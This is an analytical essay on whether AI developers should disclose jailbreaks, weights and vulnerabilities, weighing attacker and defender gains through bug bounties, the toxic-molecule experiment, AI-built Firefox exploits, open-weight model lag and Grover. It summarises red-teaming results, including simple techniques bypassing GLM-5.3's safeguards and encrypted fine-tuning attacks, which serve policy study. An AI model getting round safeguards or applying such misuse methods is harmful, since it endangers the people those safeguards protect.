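In 2025 Anthropic ran a bounty for its first Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters trained on examples generated from written rules about what is allowed. The filters had cut the success rate of attacks from 86% to 4.4% in Anthropic's own comparison, but the company reported that bounty participants still found one universal jailbreak. After further testing revealed two broad kinds of weakness, the company built a successor. In over 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, testers found one high-risk flaw in that system but no universal jailbreak.

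This is an encouraging result, but the number of attempts makes it look stronger than it is. If each attempt were an independent random draw, 198,000 attempts without a universal jailbreak would imply, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about one in 66,000 produces one (three divided by the number of attempts, the usual approximation). But most people try variations on the same few ideas, and 198,000 attempts in 1,700 hours is about one every 31 seconds, which leaves little time for thought. The next person may try a new idea and succeed within an afternoon. The 1,700 hours are probably a better measure of effort, and they amount to about ten months of full-time work for one person, less than a determined group of attackers could spend.

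Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lists an external bug bounty among the tests of the cyber safeguards. Amazon's researchers still produced their report within three days of the launch. Anthropic classed their findings as minor and said on 30 June that nobody had yet discovered a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. But the model had been offline for most of the three weeks since its launch, so outsiders had had little time to find one.

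Companies also contest jailbreaks that people post publicly. Kovacs, a journalist at SecurityWeek, reported that Anthropic had examined one claim about Fable 5 and concluded that the model hadn't produced some of the outputs and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. Outsiders have no good way to check such a conclusion because some of the evidence is in the company's logs. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1. Critical is the top level of the draft scale, so the statement doesn't rule out less severe jailbreaks.

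### The UK agencies and the G7

In September 2025, the NCSC and the UK's AI Security Institute supported bounties for finding ways to bypass AI safeguards in a joint post, *From bugs to bypasses*. According to Professional Security, they distinguish between "Safeguard Bypass Bounty Programmes" and "Safeguard Bypass Disclosure Programmes". Their advice draws partly on the institute's experience of judging a public contest to attack AI agents.

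Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that the agencies hoped bounties would help keep safeguards effective after release and encourage a culture of responsible disclosure. They advised developers to define the scope clearly, look for and address weaknesses themselves before inviting the public, and make reports easy to track and reproduce. They also warned that sorting reports can take a lot of work, and that having a programme doesn't automatically make a model safer.

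Despite the magazine's headline, the agencies didn't settle whether findings should become public. They listed "How public and open should such programs be?" as a question for further research, along with how to judge severity and how to handle attacks that carry over between models. They therefore support inviting reports, but citing them in favour of either NDAs or publication would overstate their position.

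The G7 countries' Hiroshima code of conduct, a voluntary code from 2023 for organisations that develop advanced AI, goes slightly further. It encourages developers to consider helping outsiders and users to find and report flaws after release, for example through bounties, contests and prizes. It also recommends that developers share information, where appropriate, with each other, governments, researchers and civil society about attempts to get around safeguards. A company that runs a bounty and keeps all the results to itself follows the first recommendation but may not follow the second.

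### Bounties with secrecy clauses

A company might reasonably cite its bug bounty as evidence of openness, since it has invited strangers to attack its product. Whether the bounty provides transparency depends on what people outside the company can learn from it.

Suppose three people found universal jailbreaks in the first week of OpenAI's biology challenge. OpenAI and the winners would know, but under the NDA the public would see the same web page as if nobody had succeeded. When OpenAI doubled the reward in July, it didn't say how many people had taken part in the GPT-5.5 programme or whether anyone had won. A bounty on these terms may well improve security, but it doesn't add to transparency unless the company publishes the results.

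A bug bounty with private submissions could reduce how much is published about a model's vulnerabilities. Rethink Priorities pointed out in 2023 that some people would test models for their own reasons and publish what they found, and that such a bounty pays them not to publish. It is hard to know how often this happens, because other participants would never have tested the model without the money. Secrecy can also discourage people from submitting reports the developer wants. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote a commenter who was interested in the GPT-5.5 bounty but thought that an NDA was "a lot to ask".

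The clauses may also hinder fixes at other companies. It isn't clear that someone who has reported a jailbreak under one of these NDAs is allowed to tell another company whose model has the same weakness. The first company could pass the information on, but it has no obligation to the participant to do so.

There is a good case for some secrecy. In biology, the model's answers may be dangerous even after the jailbreak is fixed, and a method that one company has blocked may still work on other models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this and would keep harmful outputs and full prompts secret. But they would let participants describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable delay, and allow them to tell governments and other affected companies. They also want regular figures on how many jailbreaks people report, how serious these are and how long fixes take, and none of this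 would help an attacker much.

Anthropic publicly disclosed the universal jailbreak from its 2025 bug bounty. After the Fable 5 episode, it also promised to notify the US government quickly of significant jailbreaks and to share new safeguards for independent testing. Both steps were voluntary. Participants in bounty programmes still depend on the company's consent, and researchers who work outside them have patchy legal protection.

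When Anthropic reports a flaw in somebody else's software, it keeps the right to publish if the deadline passes without a fix. It doesn't give that right to people who report weapons-related jailbreaks to Anthropic. Some of this difference is justified, since publishing an unfixed jailbreak of this kind could be reckless. It seems much harder to justify banning them from saying, a year after the fix, that the jailbreak existed.

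## Does withholding information deprive attackers of anything?

OpenAI and Anthropic stop participants in their weapons bounties from publishing, which makes sense only if attackers would learn something useful from the reports. Developers assume the same thing whenever they give misuse as a reason to disclose less. The full argument for withholding a piece of information has four premises:

1. The information would help someone who wants to cause harm.
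2. People who want to cause harm are able to use it.
3. They would not soon get it some other way.
4. Defenders would gain less from it than attackers.

Someone who accepts all four premises should conclude that publication would increase misuse, though it might still be worthwhile for reasons unrelated to security, such as faster scientific progress. How much defenders gain matters only if the first three premises hold. If attackers would gain nothing from a disclosure, there is no harm for the defenders' gains to outweigh.

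*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) gives a framework for checking the premises about attackers. It considers two factors. The first is counterfactual possession, which means that attackers would acquire the knowledge even without publication, for instance by discovering it themselves or hearing it from other attackers. The second is attackers' capacity to absorb and apply what they read. Shevlane and Dafoe wrote about AI research papers, but both ideas also apply to a jailbreak or a set of weights.

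### An invented example

Suppose that 1,000 people would like to use a certain piece of knowledge to cause harm. 100 of them already have it, and each causes one unit of harm. A researcher then publishes the knowledge, and it reaches the other 900. Most of them can't do anything with it, but 5% can, and each of those also causes one unit. The extra harm is

$$900 \times 0.05 \times 1 = 45$$

so the total rises from 100 to 145 if nobody uses the publication to improve a defence.

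Each number in the calculation corresponds to a premise. The 900 are the people who would otherwise lack the knowledge, the 0.05 is the share who can use it, and the 1 is how much harm it lets each of them do. Because the numbers are multiplied, the case for secrecy fails if any of them is close to zero, even if the others are large. Secrecy also does not reduce the original 100 units.

The example assumes that none of the 900 would ever find the knowledge on their own. Suppose instead that 15 of them would have worked it out within a few weeks. People who can discover something can nearly always use it too, so those 15 are probably all among the 45, and publication adds only about 30. Taking 2% off the 45, because the 15 are just under 2% of the 900, would give 44 and probably overstate what publication adds.

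Shevlane and Dafoe describe a "Goldilocks zone" of capability, in which people are skilled enough to use published knowledge but not to discover it themselves. Publication makes the most difference to this group, because less capable people can't apply the knowledge and more capable people would have discovered it anyway.

The zone's width depends on the knowledge. If only a handful of the world's best scientists could have had an idea, almost nobody is above the zone. If the publication includes a finished program that anyone can run, almost nobody is below it. The parts of a single publication can also help different people:

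| What the researcher publishes | Who gains most from it, according to Shevlane and Dafoe |
|---|---|
| The scientific insight | Highly capable people who couldn't quite have had the idea themselves |
| The code | Less capable people, since experts could rewrite it from the paper |
| The weights | People who can't afford to train the model |

A developer that withholds only one of these is choosing which attackers to hinder. If it publishes the insight and withholds the weights, a well-funded government loses very little, but a small gang of fraudsters may lose a lot.

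### Toxic molecules and old software flaws

People often cite an experiment with drug-design software as evidence that publishing AI research could help attackers. The experiment began with an invitation to a conference where, according to *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective*, speakers often feel encouraged to think about how people could misuse their work. The paper reports that in 2021 one speaker presented his company's attempt to generate possible nerve agents with the software. Urbina and colleagues published the work in 2022.

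The program was trained on public data. It normally favours molecules that it predicts will be useful and penalises those it predicts will be toxic, but the team made it reward toxicity instead. In under six hours it generated tens of thousands of candidates, including VX, one of the most lethal known nerve agents, and thousands of similar structures that it predicted would be even more toxic.

Nobody made or tested any of the molecules, so the review *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* concludes only that such a program is easy to redirect, not that the new molecules would be as toxic as predicted. Many people have drawn a broader conclusion. Urbina and colleagues published the result as a warning and withheld the operational detail.

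What an attacker would gain depends on which part of the work they get. The basic idea, to reward what the program used to penalise, is so simple that anyone who discusses the experiment reveals it. The list of molecules is more specific, but it contains predictions, some of which are presumably wrong. Someone with the list would still need to find a way to make one of the substances, obtain the ingredients and avoid being poisoned. An attacker also has little need for something deadlier than VX, which governments have known about for decades.

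A government with its own chemical laboratories could do more with the list, but it could also run the search itself now that it knows the search works. Fairly few attackers therefore seem able to use the list but unable to produce it, so withholding it probably prevented only a little misuse. Withholding it was still sensible, because readers of the warning did not need the list either.

Information about software flaws can also be less useful to attackers than it appears. Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, wrote in mid-September that he hadn't seen much evidence of attackers routinely using AI to create zero-days, which are attacks on flaws that have no fix yet. Most criminals want easy money, and flaws that are years old still get them into plenty of systems, so learning about a new flaw may not help them much.

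Sanabria was writing about opportunists, who attack the easiest targets. A spy trying to get into a specific, well-defended network has much more use for a new flaw. Sanabria also expected criminals to adopt AI quickly if it became good enough to do the whole job for them, so the usefulness of the same disclosure can change over time.

### Laboratory novices and Firefox exploits

Attackers can use a publication only if they come across it, understand it, and have whatever else the attack requires. Shevlane and Dafoe call this last condition sufficiency. A finished exploit may be nearly sufficient by itself, whereas someone who reads a paper on growing viruses still needs equipment, materials and practical skill.

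In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how far beginners get with information alone. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory between June and August 2025. Together, the participants' tasks modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a gene therapy virus in place of a dangerous one. Participants worked alone, without written procedures, and had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

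Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 participants to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The main measure of success was finishing the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI finished all three (5.2%), as did five without it (6.6%), a difference easily explained by chance. The companies' safety classifiers were off, so filtering doesn't explain why the AI group did no better.

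The trial's group without AI is arguably more relevant to publication than the group with it. These 76 people could read almost everything that biologists have put on the public internet, and 71 of them still failed. Their success rate of 6.6% happens to be close to the 5% in the invented example, though with only five successes the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 15%. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows what to do with one's hands, which is hard to learn from text.

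AI did seem to help with parts of the work. The AI group grew cells successfully more often (69% against 55%) and about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. Pooling all the tasks afterwards, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an uncertainty range from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

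These results are already dated. Models from mid-2025 often gave participants wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and newer models probably make fewer such mistakes. Most participants in Anthropic's exercise with Mythos 5.2 thought the model indispensable, though they only had to write reports, not keep cells alive. A real group of attackers might also include a trained biologist or keep trying for longer than eight weeks.

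Attackers' capacity matters less with software, where an AI agent can do the practical work as well as the reading. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, tested this on Firefox, whose programmers publish security fixes in its source code before the corrected version reaches users. Lee used GLM-5.3, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, to turn such fixes into working exploits for six releases, at about $1,000 each.

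The fixes were already public, so attackers had the same information as before, but more of them could use it. Using it once took a specialist, and now anyone with $1,000 and some idea of what to ask for can do it. If AI raised the share of attackers able to use such information from 5% to 20% in the invented example, publication would add 180 units of harm instead of 45.

An exploit is only part of an attack. One of the Firefox exploits was a website that let an attacker copy files from any visitor's computer, but the attacker would still have had to get people to visit. AI may also help more attackers discover flaws without any publication, which would increase the original 100. AI therefore moves both ends of the Goldilocks zone towards less capable people, and it isn't obvious whether the zone gets wider or narrower.

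### GPT-2 and the two students

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2 but withheld the weights of the larger versions because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake reviews, comments and news. It then released the model in stages, which it described as an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from software security.

Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, replicated OpenAI's GPT-2 and published their version. They wanted to show that a malicious person could easily do the same, and that withholding part of the work was therefore futile. Gokaslan also pointed out to Shevlane and Dafoe that people who report software flaws often wait only about a month before publishing, whereas OpenAI waited several.

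The students could work from OpenAI's published paper on GPT-2, so their replication is good evidence that withholding weights doesn't stop capable people for long if they have the method. It is weak evidence of what would have happened if OpenAI had kept the research secret, because far fewer people could have built the model without knowing that the approach worked. Shevlane and Dafoe similarly distinguish between recreating a model from a paper and having the original insight.

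The students showed that others could get the model, but by publishing their version they also gave it to people who could never have replicated it. A propagandist without the skill or the computers to train GPT-2 was in the Goldilocks zone for its weights, and OpenAI's decision to withhold them would have continued to matter for that person if nobody else had published them. The students' replication was partly intended to make withholding futile, which matters when the case is used as evidence that withholding is futile.

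Some critics of OpenAI objected instead that GPT-2's text was too hard to control for the model to be useful in a disinformation campaign. This was reasonable at the time, but other researchers soon built models whose text could be controlled, for example by supplying the title of a news article. Shevlane and Dafoe conclude that developers should consider all the models a piece of research is likely to lead to, since later models may not share the first one's weaknesses.

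### Facts that leak through an API

Attackers can also learn some facts about a model by using it. In 2024, researchers queried commercial language models through their ordinary APIs and worked out details that the companies had kept secret, including the size of some models' internal layers. For some models, they also recovered a small part of the weights.

This undermines the premise that outsiders wouldn't soon get the information, at least for that kind of fact. The case for publishing such facts isn't much stronger as a result, because the size of a layer is of little use to most attackers and more likely to interest competitors.

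The same method does not come close to producing a complete copy of a leading model. Copying becomes much harder as models get larger, and a company can change what its API returns once it learns of an attack. A developer can therefore keep its weights secret for a long time even if its API leaks smaller facts, and would be wrong to treat the whole system as either hidden or exposed.

### How far behind the open-weight models are

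Someone who can't get the weights of a leading model can wait for another developer to release the weights of a similar one. Several groups have estimated how long the wait is.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long ago a publicly available closed model first matched the best open-weight model's score on an index of general ability. On 3 December, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. The first closed model to do that well was Claude Fable 5.1, 93 days before. The gap was 64 days when Kimi's weights were released on 4 November, and it has grown since because no better open-weight model has appeared. The research group Epoch AI has made a similar calculation with its own index.

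Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, and the UK's AI Security Institute both estimate how far behind open-weight models are in hacking in particular. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on public tests with results on private ones, whose questions developers can't see.

| Estimate | Field | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, best model from any country | General ability | 93 days |
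| Raschka, best US model (Amazon Ergo) | General ability | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, public tests | Various | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, private tests | Various | 8–10 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| AI Security Institute | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months, down from 6–10 through most of 2025 |

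The lag on private tests is probably longer because some developers train their models, deliberately or not, on material that resembles the public tests. An attacker needs a model that can do real work, so the private tests may be the better guide, and the wait may be longer than Raschka's three months. Raschka also notes that closed developers have their models for some time before anyone else can use them, a period his method doesn't count.

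Whichever figure is right, attackers would have to wait months rather than years for an equivalent model. That is far longer than the few weeks for which people usually keep a software flaw private, but a developer can't rely on withholding weights as permanent protection.

The lag also depends partly on how much the leading developers disclose. Developers of open-weight models read the leaders' papers, and some may train on the answers of closed models (distillation). If the leaders published less and guarded their APIs better, the lag might grow. If disclosure is one reason the followers are only a few months behind, it is circular to cite that short lag as evidence that disclosure does no harm.

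All of these figures measure capability. They don't measure how soon an attacker would learn the details of a filter or the wording of an unpublished jailbreak. Attackers can spread this information by sharing it, but the early attacks that Bilge and Dumitraş traced suggest that some keep it to themselves, and they have much the same reason to protect a valuable secret as a company does.

### What a delay is worth

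Anthropic's decision in April 2026 not to sell Claude Mythos Preview widely has since become a test of whether delaying access helps. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) explains that the company expected other developers to match the model's hacking abilities eventually and wanted to give defenders a head start. The defenders it chose used the time to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software.

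About five months after the announcement, Fasano and colleagues judged that a comparable model had arrived in GLM-5.3, which Lee later used on Firefox. They got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques. Fasano and colleagues had an interest in this conclusion because they work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also assessed the model and rated it the most capable open-weight model for cyber operations.

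The delay may still have prevented harm, even though attackers got a similar capability anyway. If the extra 45 units of harm in the invented example occur every month, five months of secrecy prevent 225 units, even if every attacker has the knowledge from the sixth month on.

The calculation changes if each attacker strikes only once. Someone who needs the knowledge for a single large theft will commit it in September instead of April, and the victims will lose the same amount. As with the software flaws that Mitra and Ransbotham studied, a delay then helps only if potential victims become harder to attack in the meantime. Finding 10,000 vulnerabilities is a good start, but potential victims are no safer until those vulnerabilities are fixed.

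### "Others will publish anyway"

Developers and researchers often say that withholding something is pointless because somebody else will soon publish it. Grover's developers, who built the 2019 model to generate fake news for study, defended publishing it partly by arguing that malicious people could easily build their own. The developers first gave the larger models' weights only to researchers who emailed them, then released them to everyone several months later.

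Shevlane and Dafoe accept that a publication does less harm if attackers discover the same information on their own, but they say researchers should not discount the harm because other researchers might publish it. They advise researchers to ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

Suppose three laboratories have made the same discovery, and publication by any one of them would cause 45 extra units of harm. Each expects the other two to publish, concludes that its own silence would achieve nothing, and publishes. Afterwards, each can truthfully say that the others published too. This excuse is accurate for each laboratory alone, but it can't be a good rule for all three, because the harm would not have occurred if they had all kept quiet.

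The argument is weaker if a fourth laboratory will publish regardless of what the other three do. By withholding their work, the three then gain at most a delay, which may or may not justify the drawbacks. Shevlane and Dafoe would exclude this consideration, along with the argument that a paper adds only a little to what is already public. That seems too strict. If a working jailbreak has been on a popular forum for a month, a researcher who declines to describe it in a paper isn't protecting anyone. But their rule does guard against a real mistake, because a hundred papers that each add a negligible amount can together add a lot.

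Much therefore depends on whether the other publishers would respond to restraint, and there is some evidence that they might. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, as saying that Z.ai had delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights and publicly justified this on safety grounds. To the researcher's knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had done so before. The delay was short, since the story appeared in mid-August and the weights were public by the end of September. If Fasano and colleagues are right about how easily attackers can bypass the safeguards, the delay also didn't add much safety. But it shows that Z.ai considers the consequences of publishing to some extent, and its next delay could be longer.

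### Misuse that nobody can observe

The evidence on all three premises is indirect, because nobody can observe what would have happened if a developer had released what it withheld. GPT-2's uneventful record can't show what an immediate release would have done, because people had months of warning before they could download the full model. Altman may well be right, though, that OpenAI worried too much about it.

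In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) revisits his argument from early autumn that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview's weights had come out in April. His evidence was that GLM-5.3, which he considered comparable, had been available for over a month without much visible change. He expected some more cyberattacks, but not the disaster that some commentators had predicted.

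A rush of reports of critical vulnerabilities followed, which people called "Black October". By the end of the month, Lambert still largely stood by his argument but was nervous about it. He doubted that "fine" was the right word for an expensive and turbulent period in which the software industry would have to change how it works.

Neither the quiet September nor the bad October shows whether withholding deprived attackers of anything. GLM-5.3 reached the public after selected defenders had spent months using Mythos Preview to look for flaws, whereas a release in April would have given them no head start. A quiet month could mean that the danger was never great or that the delay worked. The reports in October are ambiguous too, since defenders who find and fix many flaws also produce many reports. Criminals who break into a system don't usually say which model they used or whether they could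 have managed without it.

Researchers studying ordinary software flaws can get around some of this by comparing thousands of cases that different finders disclosed in different ways. Hong and colleagues could randomly assign people to use AI or not. But leading models come out a few at a time, and both attackers and defenders have better tools at each release than they had at the last. Nobody can release a model to half the world's attackers and withhold it from the rest.

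## Does disclosure help defenders less than attackers?

A publication that helps attackers may also prompt somebody to build a defence. In the invented example, which left this out, publication raised harm from 100 units to 145. A defence would have to remove 31% of that new total to bring harm back to 100. Someone who withholds information on security grounds is assuming that defenders won't achieve that reduction.

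### What a defence has to achieve

Shevlane and Dafoe list the factors that determine how much defenders gain from publication. Someone has to look for a defence, and publication may lead more people to do so. A workable defence has to exist, which is more likely if the weakness is superficial than if it is built into how the system works. People then have to adopt the defence, which takes minutes if one company can change a website's code, and years if millions of people must each replace something at their own expense.

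Three made-up numbers can stand for these factors, and multiplying them gives the share of harm that the defence removes:

| | Chance that someone finds a defence | Harm it prevents where people use it | Potential victims who adopt it | Harm removed | Harm left, out of 145 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software patch | 90% | 100% | 80% | 72% | 40.6 |
| Defence against voice fraud | 50% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 130.5 |

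Publishing the software flaw is clearly worthwhile, since 40.6 is far below the original 100. Publishing a better way to imitate voices leaves the world worse off, even though it led to a defence.

The result in the first row is less certain than it looks. If half the attackers who meet a patched computer go on to find an unpatched one, the patch removes only 36% of the harm, barely above the break-even point. Defenders might also have found the flaw without the publication. If the chance of that was more than about 74%, and 80% of users would also have installed the resulting patch, silence would have led to less harm than publication.

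Shevlane and Dafoe think that, in the case of AI, defenders would often have known the disclosed information anyway. Many attacks would take place on large platforms such as Facebook, whose owners employ many AI researchers. Warning defenders is also unnecessary when a technology has a single, obvious misuse.

### Patches, master keys, viruses and centrifuges

Ordinary software is a favourable case for disclosure. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically.

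Locks are harder to fix than software. Many hotels and office buildings have a master key that opens every door. In 2003 the security researcher Matt Blaze published a way to work out the master key from a single ordinary one. He acknowledged that no simple measure short of giving up master keys would fully prevent this. Building managers would have had to do that by hand, one building at a time, and would have lost a useful system. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. Blaze came from computer security, where publishing a flaw usually leads to a fix.

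For some viruses, there may be no fix to distribute. Research on how to make a new pathogen could help people develop a vaccine, but HIV still has no vaccine after decades of work. Publication might be justified if scientists could develop a treatment reasonably quickly.

Nuclear engineering is the most lopsided of these cases. Publishing research on uranium enrichment in the 1960s would have made it easier for India and Pakistan to destroy each other's cities, but it wouldn't have helped anyone build better bunkers. Defenders can use some basic facts about the bomb, such as the size of the explosion and the danger of fallout, but they don't need to know how to make one. However, Shevlane and Dafoe note that a country with its own bomb may deter an attack.

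For this reason they distrust slogans borrowed from computer security, such as "let users decide for themselves". That is good advice when users can install a patch, but it doesn't help much when they can do nothing about the danger.

### Habits that nobody can patch

In 2019 criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive over the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is useful and which no software update can remove. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI misuse often works this way, because AI can do things that people normally take as evidence of another person. Everyone can be warned to be suspicious, but constant suspicion is tiring and may lead people to distrust true information as well.

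Software that detects artificial voices would be of limited help, because someone would have to run it on private calls, pay for the computing and deal with the ordinary conversations it flagged by mistake. For such reasons, Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively judge that publishing AI research does security more harm than good in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than disclosure does in computer security.

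That was a reasonable judgement in 2020, but it fits some present dangers better than others. Much of the misuse that developers now fear is hacking, which exploits weaknesses in software that programmers can patch. People can also change some habits. A company's finance department can insist on calling back on a known number before it sends money, although getting every family to do the same is harder.

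Safeguards on a hosted model differ because the developer can update them for everyone at once. Suppose that publishing a jailbreak gives the developer a 90% chance of finding a fix that stops half the harm. With full adoption, the fix removes an expected 45% of the harm, which is enough to justify publication in the example. But a private report could have produced the same fix without the extra 45 units of harm. If people have already downloaded the model's weights, adoption would be close to zero among those who would misuse it.

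### Grover

Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) used an experiment to argue for openness in *Defending Against Neural Fake News*. They built Grover, a model that writes a news article from details such as a headline, a date and a website to imitate. People rated the trustworthiness of real propaganda at 2.19 out of 3, and at 2.42 after Grover had rewritten it.

The team then trained Grover as a detector on 5,000 of its own articles and 5,000 written by people. It told the two apart with 92% accuracy, compared with 73% for the best of the other detectors and 50% for guessing.

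Grover probably detects its own articles well because of how it picks words. At each step, it ranks the possible next words by probability and excludes the least likely few per cent. Human writers sometimes use such words. If the cut-off excludes the bottom 4%, and a human writer has a 4% chance of using an excluded word each time, the chance that 100 human words include none of them is $0.96^{100}$, or about 1.7%. A long article without any is therefore suspicious. But checking for this requires locating the generator's cut-off, and a copy of the generator is best suited to that.

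Zellers and colleagues concluded that releasing generators like Grover was critical, since defenders would otherwise have little recourse. They added that Grover worked as a detector even against a much larger generator. That is a generous reading of their results, because accuracy fell to 71% when the generator was about 12 times the detector's size.

Another of their results is stronger evidence for release. When defenders had only 16 to 256 articles from an attacker's model, a detector trained on those alone did no better than chance. Adding thousands of articles from a smaller version of Grover raised its accuracy to about 78%. A public model can therefore help defenders prepare for a stronger private one, at least when the two are as closely related as these were.

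Rowan Zellers, one of the developers, defended the release in The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover*. He thought the danger was limited for now because Grover's articles were easy to detect and an attacker would need a lot of human labour to keep them on message. He put the cost of training the largest Grover at only $35,000, so a serious attacker could afford to train a larger model. He also argued that researchers needed the weights to study both attacks and defences. He was less happy that his team had made up its own rules for vetting the more than 30 research groups that received the largest model. He wanted the whole field to agree on norms, including one against releasing attacks too early without accompanying defences.

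Other researchers used what the team released. Ji, Kulkarni and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Semantic Perturbations on Grover*, tested the detector on altered news articles and found weaknesses that later versions could address. *Detecting Cross-Modal Inconsistency to Defend Against Neural Fake News* (2020) extended the defence to articles with pictures and captions. It also cites a finding that models such as Grover could not accurately detect fake reviews, despite the detector's success with news. The University of Washington's project page, *Grover* (2019), warned that the detector's accuracy might fall in practice.

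Defences against known attacks have continued to appear. Some developers let customers train a model further through an API, and an attacker can encrypt harmful training examples so that they look like gibberish to anyone who checks. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained many models to have particular behaviours, then trained a small add-on that gets each model to describe what it has learned. The add-on also worked on models trained in very different ways, and it detected attacks that used encrypted examples. The team published its code and models.

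These cases are good evidence that openness leads to research on defences, but much weaker evidence that the defences removed 31% of any harm, because a detector protects nobody until a platform or reader uses it.

### Hiding a lending rule

Attackers can also study a detector. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that when Grover's developers discarded every article their detector caught, the remaining articles were harder to detect, until the detector had trained on many of them. An attacker with a copy of the detector could filter fake news in the same way. Banks have a similar worry about their rules for spotting fraud or granting loans. The company behind a widely used American credit score keeps its exact formula secret so that people can't game it.

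*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) studied whether this kind of secrecy works. Suppose people with a credit score of at least 600 will repay a loan and others won't. Anyone can raise their score by up to 50 points with tricks, such as holding several credit cards, that don't make them more likely to repay. A bank that expects this can publish a minimum score of 650. Everyone who would repay can reach that score and nobody else can, so the bank makes no mistakes, although some applicants who would repay have to use the tricks to qualify.

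If the bank keeps the bar secret, applicants have to guess it from what happened to their friends:

| Where applicants think the bar is | What happens |
|---|---|
| 650 (correct) | The bank makes no mistakes |
| 640 | Applicants from 600 to 650 stop short of the bar, and the bank refuses all of them |
| 660 | Applicants from 600 to 610 think the bar is out of reach, don't try, and get no loan |

If applicants guess 10 points too low, everyone in a 50-point band misses out on a loan they deserved. Small errors can have such large effects because people who game a rule tend to do only as much as they think they must.

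Ghalme and colleagues define the price of opacity as the bank's error rate when applicants respond to their guess, $\hat{f}$, minus its error rate when they respond to the actual rule, $f$:

$$\text{price of opacity} = \text{err}(f, \hat{f}) - \text{err}(f, f)$$

They prove that secrecy makes the bank less accurate if hiding the rule changes the outcome for more than twice as many people as the published rule would misjudge. Suppose the published rule misjudges 5% of applicants, and hiding it means that the bank refuses 12% of applicants whom it would otherwise have approved. At most 5% were mistaken approvals, so at least 7% are creditworthy people whom the bank now refuses. Its error rate rises from 5% to at least 7%.

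Hiding the rule can also help. In the lending example, this happens if the bank forgets to allow for gaming and sets the bar at 600. Publishing that bar lets in everyone from 550 up. The benefit of hiding it depends on what applicants guess. If they guess 590, those who try to game the rule fall short, and the bank makes no mistakes. But if they guess 610, everyone from 560 up still gets in, so hiding the bar helps very little.

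Ghalme and colleagues also simulated gaming with 20,222 loan records from Prosper, an American lending site. When applicants had seen only a few past decisions, secrecy raised the error rate by about nine percentage points. When they had seen 4,096, it still raised the rate by about four points. Secrecy did the most harm to people with few useful contacts. One simulated applicant would have qualified on her true figures, but nearly all her contacts had been refused, so she misjudged the rule, altered her figures and lost the loan. The simulation treated Prosper's own risk scores as correct, so it doesn't show how many real loans would have gone unpaid.

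This result applies only partly to AI safeguards. Most people who ask a chatbot for help don't tailor their requests to its filters, so hiding a filter's details misleads fewer of them. But a biologist whose harmless question gets blocked is much like the refused applicant. A developer could tell her which subjects the filter covers without revealing exactly what triggers it.

### Publishing a hiring rule

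Gaming is less of a problem when people can meet a rule only by doing something useful. In *Algorithmic Transparency With Strategic Users*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020) modelled a firm that wants to hire talented people but can't observe talent directly, so it relies on two signals. One is education, which takes effort and makes people better at the job. The other is a trait, such as wearing glasses, that correlates with talent but doesn't affect the work, and that anyone can fake easily.

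Suppose that 50 of 100 applicants are talented, and that 40 of them and 10 of the others wear glasses. If the firm secretly hires people with glasses, it gets 40 talented employees and 10 mistakes. Suppose also that the job is worth 100 to an applicant, and that a degree costs talented applicants 50 and the others more than 100. Talented applicants already have an 80% chance of being hired, so a degree could raise their expected gain by at most 20, and they don't get one.

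Once the firm publishes its rule, every applicant wears glasses and the clue becomes useless. The firm has to judge by education instead, so the 50 talented applicants get a degree and the others don't. The firm ends up with 50 talented, educated employees and makes no hiring mistakes.

The applicants are worse off. The average gain falls from 80 to 50 for the talented ones and from 20 to zero for the others. Wang and colleagues find that in most cases where the firm prefers transparency, applicants would prefer secrecy, which weakens the case for demanding transparency on the applicants' behalf.

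Publishing the rule would hurt the firm if a degree cost even talented applicants more than 100, because nobody would get one and the firm would have given up its only useful clue. Transparency therefore helps when the rule also includes something applicants find worth working for. Publishing is sometimes better for the firm even though the model favours secrecy by assuming that applicants never discover a secret clue on their own.

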